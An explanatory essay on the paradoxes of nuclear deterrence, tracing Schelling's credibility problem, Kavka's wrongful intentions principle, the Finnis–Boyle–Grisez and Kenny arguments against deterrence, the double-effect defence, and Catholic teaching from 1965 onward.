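# Paradoxes of deterrence and the wrongful intentions principle

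## How nuclear deterrence works and what a deterrent intention is

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A state may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, yet if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might protect nobody. The paradoxes of deterrence are the contradictions that seem to arise when one asks whether such an intention can be right or rational. Much of the dispute concerns the wrongful intentions principle, according to which it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka named the principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), and many of the philosophers who wrote on the subject in the 1980s were replying to him.

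### Deterrence by retaliation

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling defined deterrence roughly as influencing people's choices by influencing how they expect the deterrer to respond. He added that deterrence requires some common interest as well as a conflict. For example, two drivers approaching a crossing each want to go first, but neither wants a collision. Parents deter children and courts deter criminals in the same way. Schelling used the word *compellence* for threats meant to make someone act rather than refrain from acting.

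A state can also discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, for instance with fortifications or air defences, but such defences offer little protection against nuclear weapons. In *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, Lee (1985) observed that the missile defences the US government was then proposing would have to be almost perfectly effective to protect cities. Nuclear deterrence therefore relies mainly on the threat of punishment, most of which would fall on people who had no say in the attack.

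A state can punish an attacker only if enough of its weapons survive the attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Schelling gave the example of a state that needs 100 missiles left after the enemy's first strike, when each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns N missiles and the enemy fires k missiles at each of them, about N × (1/2)^k will survive. To leave fewer than 100, the enemy has to fire more than 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. The number of missiles the attacker needs for each missile it targets thus rises from about one to about three, which led Schelling to conclude that large arsenals on both sides can be more stable than small ones. He welcomed missile submarines for a similar reason. A state whose missiles the enemy cannot find has no need to strike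 first, so those missiles are reassuring even to the other side.

Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two rivals can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Schelling compared it to the old custom of exchanging hostages, except that the hostages now remain in their own countries. According to Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015), American planners' standard for "assured destruction" was the ability to kill 33 per cent of the Soviet population in a second strike.

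Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and populations, and counterforce targeting means aiming at weapons and military forces. Schelling thought that weapons specialised for destroying the enemy's missiles were dangerous to have, since they are most useful to whoever fires first and give the other side a motive to fire even sooner. Counterforce targeting also does not reliably spare civilians, though it sounds more humane. In 1973 the US Secretary of Defense, Elliot Richardson, told Congress that American planners did not target the civilian population "per se". But Amadae points out that Soviet industry and people were in the same places, so any attack designed to cripple the country's recovery would have killed enormous numbers of civilians.

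### The credibility problem

A second strike can deter an adversary only if the adversary expects it. Schelling distinguished threats from warnings to show why this expectation is hard to create. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have good reason to call them. Someone who makes a threat, in Schelling's sense, says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes.

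He illustrated the point with a game of two moves. The first player either presses forward or holds back. If he presses forward, the second player can give way, which yields 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, or punish him, which yields 0 for both. Without a threat, the first player presses forward, since he can see that the second player would do worse by punishing him than by giving way. But if the second player binds himself beforehand to punish, the first player would get 0 for pressing forward and 1 for holding back, so he holds back, and the second player never has to punish. Any other numbers with the same order of preferences would give the same result, so the second player need not be the one who would suffer less from the punishment.

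Nuclear retaliation has the same structure. The threat is meant to prevent an attack, so it no longer has a purpose once the missiles have landed. Schelling wrote that its deterrence value is then zero and that the only remaining motive for carrying it out is the earlier commitment. The credibility problem is that a rational opponent can work this out in advance, conclude that the victim would not retaliate, and attack. Amadae's example is President Jimmy Carter, whose moral scruples, in her account, made it hard for anyone to believe that he would preside over a massive retaliation.

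Schelling's remedies all change what the threatener will want, or be able, to do later. A government can stake its reputation on carrying out the threat, or define the forbidden act so exactly that it leaves itself no room for excuses. It can cultivate an appearance of vengefulness, though he noted that this is easiest for the truly vengeful. It can also threaten a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. In a later essay, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that a convincing threat to fight abroad requires projecting the relevant intentions, having them, and even acquiring them deliberately. Acquiring such an intention is an ethical problem as well as a strategic one, because it may be an intention to kill civilians.

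The problem may not trouble real nuclear powers much. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) thought that the owners of a large arsenal can easily look frightening, because no enemy can know what they would do when angered.

### Intending, and what it is not

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, describes forming an intention for the future as committing oneself to a course of action and to certain beliefs, values and purposes. An intention is thus more than a wish or a prediction. People can later abandon an intention, or keep it but never have occasion to act on it. Lewis takes an intention to be some compound of belief and desire about one's own future conduct, so muttering "I shall" in a resolute voice is not enough to produce one.

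A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated circumstance occurs. Kavka imagines a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The neighbour happens to stay polite. Kavka judges the man to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and had killed the neighbour.

A deterrent intention is a conditional intention formed to prevent the condition from arising. Kavka calls such intentions self-stultifying because, when one succeeds, the occasion for acting on it never comes. People ordinarily intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results, so their reason for intending is also their reason for acting. A government with a deterrent intention, however, wants to *have* the intention because having it prevents an attack. It may have no desire to retaliate and a strong desire not to. Kavka uses "autonomous effects"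 for the effects an intention has merely because someone holds it, whether or not anyone carries it out.

Arguments about deterrence often fail to distinguish having a weapon, planning its use, threatening its use and intending its use. Each can occur without the next. Dworkin describes a policy of mere possession, under which the United States would keep exactly the same arsenal, form no intention either way about using it, and make this plain to everyone. Plans are weaker evidence of intention than they look. The American war plan of the early 1980s contained "massive attack options", but Lewis warned against inferring from this that anyone meant to carry them out. He supposed that planners produce as many options as they can and leave the choice to others. Even if that conjecture is wrong, having a plan does not imply intending to carry it out, since a government can order plans that it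 has resolved never to follow.

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), a study of the ethics of threats, classes a threat as a speech act that commits the speaker and also directs the hearer to do something or refrain from it. If one party only overhears another's hostile intentions, nobody has made a threat. A government bluffs when it makes a threat but has secretly decided not to carry it out. An opponent who doesn't detect the bluff will respond exactly as to a sincere threat, which is one reason the moral question about intention is separate from the strategic question about credibility.

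### The moral vocabulary

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, such as violating someone's rights, even when they would bring about more good. Absolutism is a strict form of deontology according to which certain acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences of refraining.

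These theories differ on what could make an intention wrong. As Dworkin explains, a consequentialist judges an intention only by its effects. An intention makes the intended act more likely, and it may frighten other people or harden the person who holds it. Most deontologists hold that the choice of evil is itself open to moral judgement, even if it has no effects.

The case against retaliation draws on the just-war tradition, a long-standing body of thought about when and how people may fight. Its rule of discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants, so a pilot may bomb a barracks but not a school. Its rule of proportionality forbids causing harm out of proportion to the good sought, so an army may not destroy a village to kill one sniper. Dworkin relies mainly on discrimination. He argues that even the broadest definition of combatants cannot include the millions of children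 in the enemy's country, its hospital patients, or the people in other countries who would suffer from the fallout.

Almost any military operation endangers some civilians, and the doctrine of double effect tries to separate permissible cases from murder. It holds that causing harm one foresees but does not intend may be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be. For example, one pilot might bomb a munitions factory knowing that the blast will kill families next door, while another bombs the families to terrify the workforce. The same number may die, but the first pilot's plan would succeed just as well if the houses were empty, whereas the second pilot's plan depends on the deaths. Foreseen harm must still be proportionate to the good aimed at, so anyone who appeals to double effect to defend counterforce retaliation has to show that the military gain could justify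 deaths on such a scale. The doctrine cannot justify countervalue retaliation at all, because the intended punishment is the killing of civilians.

Kavka's reasons for calling retaliation wrong do not depend on any one of these rules. He grants that retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world. He weighs these benefits against the deaths of many millions of innocent civilians, immeasurable damage to the world's economic recovery, and the chance that the added fallout would destroy the human race.

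### One puzzle about rationality and one about morality

Lee's rationality paradox consists of two claims. The first is that it is rational to threaten nuclear retaliation, although it would not be rational to retaliate if the threat failed. The second is that, in the circumstances of nuclear deterrence, it is not rational to threaten what it would not be rational to do. Together they imply that the threat is both rational and not rational. The second claim rests on the credibility problem. An opponent who knows that a state has no reason to retaliate will not believe its threat, so the state has no reason to make it.

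Lee notes that other words can replace "rational" in this scheme. Using "morally right" produces a moral paradox: it seems right to make a threat that prevents a catastrophe, wrong to carry it out, and wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. The last claim must rest on the wrongful intentions principle and the assumption that the government intends to carry out the threat. Credibility cannot support it, since an opponent may easily believe that a government will do something wicked.

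Lewis draws the same distinction for intentions. In his usage, rationality means serving one's ends, whatever their moral quality, so a tyrant who wants to keep his conquests could face the puzzle about rationality even if nobody thought his deterrent intention morally good. But Lewis also argues that the two puzzles merge when one's ends are good enough that pursuing them effectively is morally right, and urgent enough that pursuing them ineffectively would be morally wrong. Whatever serves those ends is then both rational and morally right, and whatever fails to serve them is both irrational and morally wrong. Preventing a nuclear attack seems to be such an end. An absolutist will reject the first step of this argument, because absolutists hold that no end, however good, makes every effective means right. Lewis openly accepts consequentialism in such cases, calling it "all wrong as everyday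 ethics, right as a limiting case".

In either form, the puzzle arises only under special conditions. It disappears if a bluff would deter just as well, if forming the intention is too dangerous in itself, or if retaliation would do some good. Kavka built such conditions into his definition of a special deterrent situation, in which sincerely intending to do something wrong is probably the only way to prevent a comparable or greater harm.

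### Four answers

Dworkin and the philosopher Anthony Kenny hold that retaliation and the threat of it are both wrong. Kenny infers the wrongness of the threat from the wrongness of the use, while Dworkin examines the threat directly. Kavka and Lewis think that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lewis sees no contradiction in this, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The philosopher David Gauthier, writing about rationality, argues that both are justified, because an act that would be irrational on its own can become rational by following from a rational intention. Dworkin could find nobody who believed that using nuclear weapons is legitimate but threatening to use them is not. A fourth answer, the consequentialist one, is that a policy's moral standing depends on the risks it creates and removes, not on intention.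 On this view, a policy under which nobody intends to kill civilians can be as bad as one under which somebody does, if it puts them in the same danger.

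## The argument that intending a wrong act is itself wrong

Some philosophers condemned nuclear deterrence while granting that it might keep the peace. They argued that if destroying an enemy's cities would be murder, then a government that intends to destroy them in response to an attack has already consented to murder, and does wrong even if the attack never comes. This argument relies on the wrongful intentions principle, which holds that intending a wrong act is itself wrong.

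### Why the principle seems obvious

Kavka came to doubt that the principle holds for deterrent intentions, but he tried to explain why philosophers had rarely bothered to argue for it. If a man plans a murder but the victim dies of a heart attack first, most people would think him just as bad as a man who carried out a similar plan, since only luck stopped him. If he instead drops the plan because he has thought better of it, most people would say that he has corrected a fault, which implies that the intention was already a fault. Kavka added that it is often convenient to treat an intention as the beginning of the act, which makes it natural to judge the two alike. Tollefsen (2022), in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more everyday example, in which a student who intends to cheat in an exam does wrong even if the school cancels it.

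Most of these examples show that the person is bad, which doesn't quite show that he did wrong by forming the intention. Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) quotes a more direct argument from an essay by Barry Paskins. Someone who planned to beat up an enemy and failed has less to reproach himself with afterwards than if he had succeeded, so in that sense the intention was less bad than the deed. But Paskins thought that nobody who is still deciding what to do can honestly ask whether intending an act is less wrong than doing it. Accepting that an act is forbidden means ruling it out as something one may plan or choose, so a separate rule against intending it would be unnecessary.

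The principle is old and not exclusively Catholic. Kavka thought that the medieval philosophers Abelard and Aquinas had accepted it at least implicitly, as had Butler, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick, though he cited their texts without discussing them. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Christian Vocation* (1989), finds it in the commandment against coveting, in Jesus's teaching that anger and lust are wrong even when they lead to no deed, and in Aquinas. Bentham and Sidgwick are surprising inclusions because they were consequentialists. A consequentialist can accept the principle as a rule of thumb, since an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to. Opponents of deterrence needed a stronger principle that holds even when the intention itself prevents a disaster.

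### From murder to the intention to murder

Their argument has four steps:

1. Deliberately killing the people of a city is murder, even in answer to a nuclear attack.
2. Nuclear deterrence requires people who intend, or are at least willing, to do this if an attack comes.
3. Anyone who intends or is willing to commit murder already does wrong, whether or not the occasion arises.
4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong, even if it succeeds.

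In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) explained why destroying a city is murder. She defined murder as killing innocent people on purpose, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. An enemy soldier is not innocent in her sense, even if he is blameless, because he is taking part in an unjust attack. An army may also strike his supply lines and the factories that arm him. A farmer or a tailor on the same side is innocent, however much he supports the war, because his work merely keeps people alive.

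Anscombe was not a pacifist. She thought that rulers may use force and that their soldiers may kill enemy fighters on purpose. She also blamed pacifism for weakening the rule against killing civilians. People who believe both that all killing is wicked and that some wars have to be fought may conclude that they cannot avoid wickedness and need not limit it.

Her essay is mostly about bombing cities and has little on threatening to bomb them. But near the end she discusses Christians who think they must be prepared to massacre cities in a war with Russia. She writes that they must also be prepared to tell God that they broke his law because they did not believe his promises.

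It is harder to show that deterrence requires a murderous intention. Kavka cites Kenny's essay *Counterforce and Countervalue* (1965) for the claim that deterrence will work only if the government really intends to retaliate. By 1985 Kenny thought that political leaders probably don't need this intention, and that it is enough if they have not ruled out retaliation.

Kenny did not think this concession was enough to defend deterrence. Calling an act absolutely wrong means that it is not a permissible option, so a leader who keeps it available is treating it as something he might permissibly do. He concluded that whatever shows that intending murder is wrong also shows that being willing to commit it is wrong.

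Kenny also did not think that leaders' declarations did much to deter an enemy. An enemy is afraid because the weapons exist and it cannot tell what their owners would do, which is called existential deterrence. A state might therefore deter just by having the power to destroy cities, without any guilty intention or willingness to use it. Kenny replied that a nation has this power only if particular people are willing to exercise it. Everyone in the chain of command has to be ready to give or carry out an order to massacre millions, however much they hope that it never comes. Kenny considered soldiering an honourable profession, and he was appalled that a government should make readiness for mass murder a mark of the good serviceman. His argument about the chain of command is the most convincing part of his case, because governments openly train and select crews for their readiness to obey,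 so it does not depend on guessing what a president has secretly decided.

A defender of deterrence may say that this willingness is a slight, almost metaphysical evil compared with the prevention of war. Kenny answered that it could matter a great deal in practice. The British war cabinet of the Second World War had time to reconsider its plans, and often did. A president under nuclear attack might have only the half hour of a missile's flight to identify the attacker and choose a response, so peacetime plans and attitudes would largely decide what happened. Kenny was right that the willingness is dangerous, but a consequentialist could accept that reason too, and it does not show that the willingness would be wrong if it were safe.

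Kenny asked friends who defended deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed and they had to either carry out the threat or give up what it was meant to protect. If a friend would surrender, Kenny felt that they agreed about the fundamentals and could go on to discuss risk and expense. He regarded a friend who would retaliate as "a man with murder in his heart".

### Murderous policies and dangerous ones

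Kenny thought that a murderous policy has to stop whatever the alternatives, while a merely dangerous one should stop only if something else is safer. He thought deterrence was murderous, but he also argued against people who defended it by comparing dangers.

Suppose nuclear war would be ten times as bad as Soviet domination, deterrence carries a 1 per cent risk of war, and disarmament makes domination virtually certain. If domination counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for deterrence and about 1 for disarmament, so deterrence looks about ten times better.

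Kenny objected that this calculation treats war like a storm, although part of the "risk" is that one's own government will choose to commit a massacre. People cannot, he argued, treat their own future choices as hazards that happen to them. He gave the example of a married man who has resolved to end an affair but keeps going where he is likely to meet the woman. His friends will doubt that he means it. Kenny admitted that public policy is more complicated, since one administration may build the weapons and another use them, but he held each administration responsible for what it hands on.

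Kenny also argued that the worst outcome of deterrence is so much worse than the worst outcome of disarmament that a government should avoid it whatever the probabilities. This is less persuasive, because by that reasoning a state would have to accept certain conquest to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of nuclear war. His main position does not depend on this argument, because he thought calculations of risk leave out the most important moral point, which is that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, a principle he traced to Socrates.

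### Finnis, Boyle and Grisez

The most thorough version of the argument is in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they start from "common morality", meaning the moral teaching of the Hebrew Bible as Christians have handed it down. This morality obliges people to defend a decent society and forbids them, without exception, to kill the innocent. They argue that the West could not deter the Soviet Union without intending to break this prohibition.

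To establish what Western governments intended, they studied official documents. Finnis identifies two threats in American policy. The first, which he calls a city swap, is to destroy a Soviet city in return for an attack on a Western city, to discourage further attacks. The second is final retaliation, carried out when the West has nothing left to defend. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, told Congress that US forces must always keep the option of attacking urban and industrial targets.

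Finnis argues that where a missile is aimed does not settle what the attacker intends. In a city swap, the planners might aim at a barracks, but soldiers and civilians alike would die because they were in a city destroyed to demonstrate resolve. In final retaliation, the war would already be lost, so there would be no combatants left to fight. Some survivors might be war criminals, but justice would require a trial before killing them.

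Proponents of the argument hold that an intention to do wrong is wrong even if it is conditional. Tollefsen gives the example of a bank robber who sincerely hopes that no guard will appear but intends to shoot him if he does. Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, writes that such a condition limits when a person will act on his willingness to kill but does not limit the willingness itself. Proponents also reply to the suggestion that the nuclear threat might be a bluff, arguing that the crews and officials who keep the weapons ready cannot all be bluffing.

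#### How a choice shapes the person who makes it

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis attach great importance even to a choice that is never carried out, because their general theory of ethics, set out in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), is built around free choice. In their theory, people act for reasons, and some of these, called basic goods, need no further reason behind them. Human life is a basic good. For example, someone may go to the doctor to recover, and want to recover simply because health is good.

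Through their choices people take up a stance towards these goods. Grisez's *Christian Moral Principles* distinguishes a choice from the act that carries it out. The act ends, but the choice "determines the self" until the person makes another choice that is incompatible with it. Suppose a man decides on Monday to kill a rival on Friday. On Wednesday he is still someone who has decided to kill, even while he is asleep. If the rival leaves the country on Thursday, the man loses his opportunity, but he himself changes only if he gives up his decision.

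On this view, an officer or citizen who supports the threat to destroy cities has already settled his attitude to the people who live there. Grisez says that anyone who chooses to kill a person has a will closed to the good of that person's life. According to Finnis, even if the officer hopes never to receive the order, or refuses it when it comes, he would still have done serious wrong by being willing beforehand to carry it out, just as a man who repents of a crime has still committed it.

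This explains the wrongness of the intention better than the heart attack example does, because it identifies something wrong with the would-be murderer that does not depend on the murder. But it relies on the claim that a conditional choice to kill closes a person's will to the good of life. A government might form its deterrent intention because it cares about life on both sides and wants nobody to die. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would answer that a good purpose does not make it right to choose a bad means. That answer convinces only people who already think that the goods at stake cannot be weighed against each other, or that weighing them cannot justify killing the innocent.

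#### Why they refuse to weigh outcomes

Grisez argues that there is no common scale on which to compare, say, life under a tyranny with death in a war. In his view, people who claim to have found the lesser evil chose first and described their choice as the lesser evil afterwards. His main opponent, the theologian Richard McCormick, defended such comparisons but admitted how hard they are: "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate." McCormick meant that people adopt a ranking of values, as when they go to war to protect their freedom. Grisez took this as an admission that the choice comes before the comparison, which therefore cannot justify it.

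In his lecture *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez added that nobody can forecast the outcomes anyway. Disarmament might cause immense misery, and deterrence might end in an unprecedented calamity.

The case against a common scale is strongest for goods of different kinds, such as liberty and life, and weaker when lives are on both sides. If a deterrent intention made a war much less likely, one could compare expected deaths without ranking any values. To reject that comparison, one has to say that killing people is different from failing to save them. That claim is the absolute prohibition itself and doesn't follow from the lack of a common scale.

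One can also reject consequentialism without accepting absolutism. Kavka mentions philosophers, among them Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who treat certain acts as forbidden but allow that exceptions may be necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a civilisation facing destruction may kill innocent people, though the killers still bear guilt. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered this a consequentialist exception and so thought it must fail if consequentialism is false. This is too quick, because someone who makes an exception only for catastrophes need not think that consequences decide everything else. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez therefore need a separate argument that no catastrophe is bad enough to justify an exception. Their argument is that choosing to kill an innocent person is always a choice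 against a basic good.

#### Giving up the deterrent

The authors concluded that the West had to renounce its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own. According to The New York Review of Books, they expected this to lead at best to "Finlandization", with Western states independent but subservient to Moscow, and at worst to the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. Grisez was certain that the Soviet Union would reduce the United States to a puppet. His own slogan was "Better anything than mortal sin". He rejected "better red than dead" because it assumes that the two can be compared and because he thought that some people ought to be ready to die to prevent Soviet domination. The question for him was whether they may be ready to murder to prevent it.

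Finnis wanted people to face this consequence honestly. A population that disarmed without expecting Soviet domination might change its mind when domination seemed near, and its rush to rearm could start a war. The reviewer thought the authors exaggerated the danger of conquest but suggested another danger, that fanatics might come to power in a disarmed West and rebuild the arsenal. Neither forecast could change the authors' conclusion, which does not rest on any prediction. They expected many readers to find "something perverse about the logic of this argument".

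They do not object to all deterrence. In his lecture, Grisez says that a father who may shoot a man trying to kidnap his child may also threaten to shoot him. Nuclear weapons might likewise have legitimate targets, such as an invading fleet. But he did not believe that the United States could simply withdraw its threat against cities and keep the missiles. He feared that the Soviet Union would doubt the change was permanent and be tempted to strike while the Americans were unready to retaliate.

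Finnis concluded that individual citizens may not take part in the deterrent, or support any other policy that depends on the balance of power it maintains. But he thought they may still pay all their taxes, since the money goes into a common fund and its use for weapons is an unwanted side effect. He also thought they may vote for a candidate who favours deterrence in order to keep out a worse one with a similar policy.

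### The double-effect defence

One way to defend deterrence is to accept the wrongful intentions principle but deny that retaliation has to be murder. The British defence official Michael Quinlan argued this way. Wicker (2009) reports in *Double Effect* that Quinlan admitted a nuclear strike would unavoidably kill innocent people but held that their deaths could be a "morally tolerable" side effect. He compared their deaths to those of flies on a car windscreen. The driver knows that he will kill flies, but killing them is not part of what he is doing. If a strike on a naval headquarters is permissible in the same way, so is the intention to carry it out.

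Wicker replied that whether a death is a side effect depends on the correct description of the act. In his example, a friend, Fred, asks the driver to collect flies for research by driving down the motorway, where there are also legally protected bees. Killing the flies is then part of the driver's act. Wicker argued that killing the bees is too, because the driver cannot do what Fred asks without killing them, and both men know it. In the same way, a submarine commander who obeys an order to explode a nuclear weapon near Murmansk kills the families who live there as well as the sailors. If a net let the flies through and kept out nearly all the bees, the deaths of the remaining bees would be a genuine side effect, but Wicker knew of no comparable way to protect the families.

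Wicker's argument proves too much, because if knowing that people will unavoidably die were enough to make their deaths intentional, a pilot who bombs a munitions factory would intend to kill the family next door, and double effect would excuse almost nothing. Anscombe thought the distinction between intending and foreseeing was essential to Christian ethics, and gave a clear example. Someone who goes to prison rather than do a certain thing may know that he will lose his job, but he does not intend to lose it. Wicker also defines a side effect as something for which the agent is not answerable, but under the usual doctrine people are answerable for the harm they foresee, which is why that harm has to be proportionate.

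Still, Anscombe would not have let Quinlan redescribe the act however he liked. She attacked the idea that an intention is a private mental event that a bomber could "direct" by telling himself that he only means to hit the docks. In her view, people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. Whether a government intends civilian deaths therefore depends on whether its plan requires them.

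Grisez argued that the United States sought to deter the Soviet leaders by threatening them with harm, and that the deaths of millions of civilians were an essential part of that harm. He concluded that the deaths belonged to the chosen means even if every missile was aimed at a military target. A defender of deterrence can answer that a threat may frighten an enemy with consequences that the person making it would foresee but not intend. For example, a plan to bomb a factory may deter an enemy more if he fears for the family next door, but his fear does not make the pilot intend their deaths.

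The double-effect defence might protect a government that really planned to attack only military targets, but it fails for the American policy of the 1980s that Finnis describes. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, told a Senate committee which Soviet assets American forces must be able to strike in retaliation, and he listed "their urban industrial society" first.

A purely military plan would still have to meet the test of proportionality. Kenny thought the most powerful ethical defence of deterrence relied on a limited strike on forces, transport and command. He discussed a British government exercise in which no bombs fell on inner London but several hit places around its edge. An estimated five million people in the London area would have died within two months. He expected a comparable attack on the Warsaw Pact countries to kill tens of millions. Some people would call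 this proportionate because the war against Hitler cost more lives, but Kenny pointed out that Hitler's side had caused most of those deaths. Tollefsen extends the objection to the threat, arguing that if the side effects would be disproportionate, it is unreasonable to accept them conditionally, even without any intention to kill civilians.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez cannot easily use the word "disproportionate", because they deny that harms and benefits can be measured on a common scale. Grisez reinterprets the proportionality requirement as one of fairness, under which leaders may not do to an enemy's people, even as a side effect, what they would not want the enemy's leaders to do to their own people.

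Kenny also objected that the enemy could answer a limited strike by destroying the attacker's cities. Defenders of the limited strike replied that the Soviet leaders would hold back for fear of losing their own cities. But then the limited strike is safe only because of the threat to kill whole populations, which the double-effect defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

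## The Catholic Church's judgement of nuclear deterrence since 1965

The Catholic Church teaches that it is wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, and Catholic philosophers developed much of the argument that it is also wrong to intend to kill them. Even so, the Church was slow to condemn nuclear deterrence. In 1965 its bishops condemned the destruction of cities without judging the threat to destroy them. John Paul II accepted deterrence in 1982 as a temporary measure, and in 2017 Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons.

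### The Second Vatican Council

At the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), the world's Catholic bishops issued *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), a long statement on the Church and the modern world. They declared that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities and their people is "a crime against God and man himself". They also called it criminal to order acts that deliberately violate natural law, and they denied that blind obedience could excuse anyone who carried out such orders. This is awkward for a nuclear power. Although the bishops did not draw this conclusion, it is hard to see how an officer may spend his career ready to obey an order to destroy a city if he ought to refuse it.

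The bishops mostly described deterrence itself. They wrote that states accumulate weapons to discourage attack, and that many people think this the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort". They then put the question aside with the words "Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence" and condemned the arms race because it aggravated the causes of war and consumed money that the poor needed. They wanted each side to disarm, "not unilaterally indeed", but at the same pace and under an agreement with workable safeguards.

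An absolutist would find it hard to justify waiting for an agreement. If a state's deterrent depends on an intention to commit a crime against God and man, the state should give up the intention whatever its rival does. The Council avoided this difficulty only because it never considered whether deterrence requires such an intention.

The bishops did express a different worry, that modern weapons give their owners "a kind of occasion" for committing atrocities and that a chain of events could drive people to "the most atrocious decisions". A government could run this risk without currently intending anything wicked. Half a century later, Pope Francis also cited a danger when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons.

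### John Paul II's message of 1982

The first explicit papal verdict on deterrence in these documents appears in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982), addressed to a United Nations session on disarmament. John Paul II wrote that in current conditions deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable". According to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence*, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's Secretary of State, read the message to the session in French on 11 June.

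The pope accepted deterrence only if it rested on a balance of forces and governments treated it as a step towards progressive disarmament, never as an end in itself. He called it a "minimum" that should satisfy nobody, because it always carried a real danger of explosion. He also warned that fear of falling behind would tempt each side to seek superiority and so speed up the arms race. Since no world authority could keep the peace, he thought negotiation was the only realistic response to the threat of war. FCIV's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* describes this message as the high point of the Church's conditional approval of deterrence.

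In the message, John Paul II did not discuss what a government with a deterrent intends to do. He wrote of preparing a defence strong enough to respond to an attack, but did not specify what the response would be. He may have believed that a state could deter without intending to massacre civilians, which is consistent with the wrongful intentions principle, but then his acceptance did not cover any state that planned to destroy cities. Or he may have believed that deterrence did involve this intention and accepted it anyway for the sake of peace, which would contradict the principle. His words are compatible with either reading, though the first is more charitable to a pope who was restating his predecessors' teaching.

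### The American bishops

The American bishops had to be more specific, since their own government owned one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In January 1983 they discussed a draft of their pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, at the Vatican with representatives of the European bishops' conferences, and they published it later that year. *The Challenge of Peace* begins with a presumption against war, affirms that every nation has a right and a duty to defend itself, and repeats that nobody may ever aim weapons at the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities.

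The bishops applied these principles to deterrence in passages that the philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985). They held that it is not morally acceptable "to intend to kill the innocent", even as part of a strategy for preventing nuclear war. American officials had assured them that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". The bishops did not think this was enough to make the policy moral, because the planned American strikes could still kill civilians out of all proportion to any military gain.

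The U.S. Catholic bishops declined to recommend that the United States disarm unilaterally, and gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance". In a later statement, 75 U.S. Catholic bishops summarised the conditions: deterrence could only be an interim policy, the weapons could serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, and reliance on them had to be a step towards progressive disarmament. The second condition is stricter than anything in the papal message. It rules out, for example, threatening a nuclear strike to stop an invasion by tanks and infantry.

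None of these conditions concerns what the government would do if deterrence failed. A state with a small arsenal, a modest purpose and a sincere commitment to negotiate could satisfy all three and still intend to destroy its enemy's cities in reply to an attack. The bishops had forbidden that intention elsewhere in the letter, so readers need both the prohibition and the conditions to understand what the bishops accepted.

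### McMahan's charge of inconsistency

McMahan thought the bishops had accepted the premises of the argument from intention but rejected its conclusion. He opposed nuclear deterrence on other grounds, and he wanted to persuade his allies in the peace movement to stop relying on this argument. His objection is a dilemma about whether the ban on intending to use nuclear weapons is absolute.

If the intention is not absolutely wrong, it is an evil that good consequences might outweigh, and a defender of deterrence can call it the lesser evil. McMahan quotes Sir Arthur Hockaday, who regarded it as "a morally acceptable price to pay" for peace and freedom. An opponent could reply that deterrence does not secure peace and freedom, but that is an argument about consequences, and his original point about intention would play no part in it.

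If the ban is instead absolute, a government must give up deterrence immediately. McMahan thought it should begin by announcing that it would not use its nuclear weapons in retaliation or for any other purpose. Someone who takes this view cannot justify an interim period by the dangers of sudden disarmament, since that would make the ban depend on consequences. McMahan pointed out that the bishops would never have offered a strictly conditioned acceptance of burning cities, and inferred that they did not really believe the intention to be as wrong as the act.

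He also argued that an absolute ban on the intention must make it as wrong as the act. We think the duty not to murder is stronger than the duty not to lie, and we accordingly believe that murder is the greater wrong and that fewer circumstances, if any, could excuse it. McMahan concluded that the stronger a duty is, the more wrong it always is to violate it and the fewer circumstances can excuse doing so. No circumstances excuse the violation of an absolute duty, so all such violations must be equally wrong. A government that kept the peace for fifty years with a sincere deterrent would therefore have done something as wrong as starting a nuclear war. McMahan admitted that the war would have far worse consequences and would reveal a more depraved character, but he still found it absurd that the two policies would be equally wrong in themselves.

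Catholics have good reason to reject this part of his argument. Aquinas taught that lying is never permissible, but he considered a lie told as a joke only a minor sin. A duty can therefore have no exceptions even though some violations of it are minor. The bishops could say that intending to destroy a city is never permissible but is much less wrong than destroying it.

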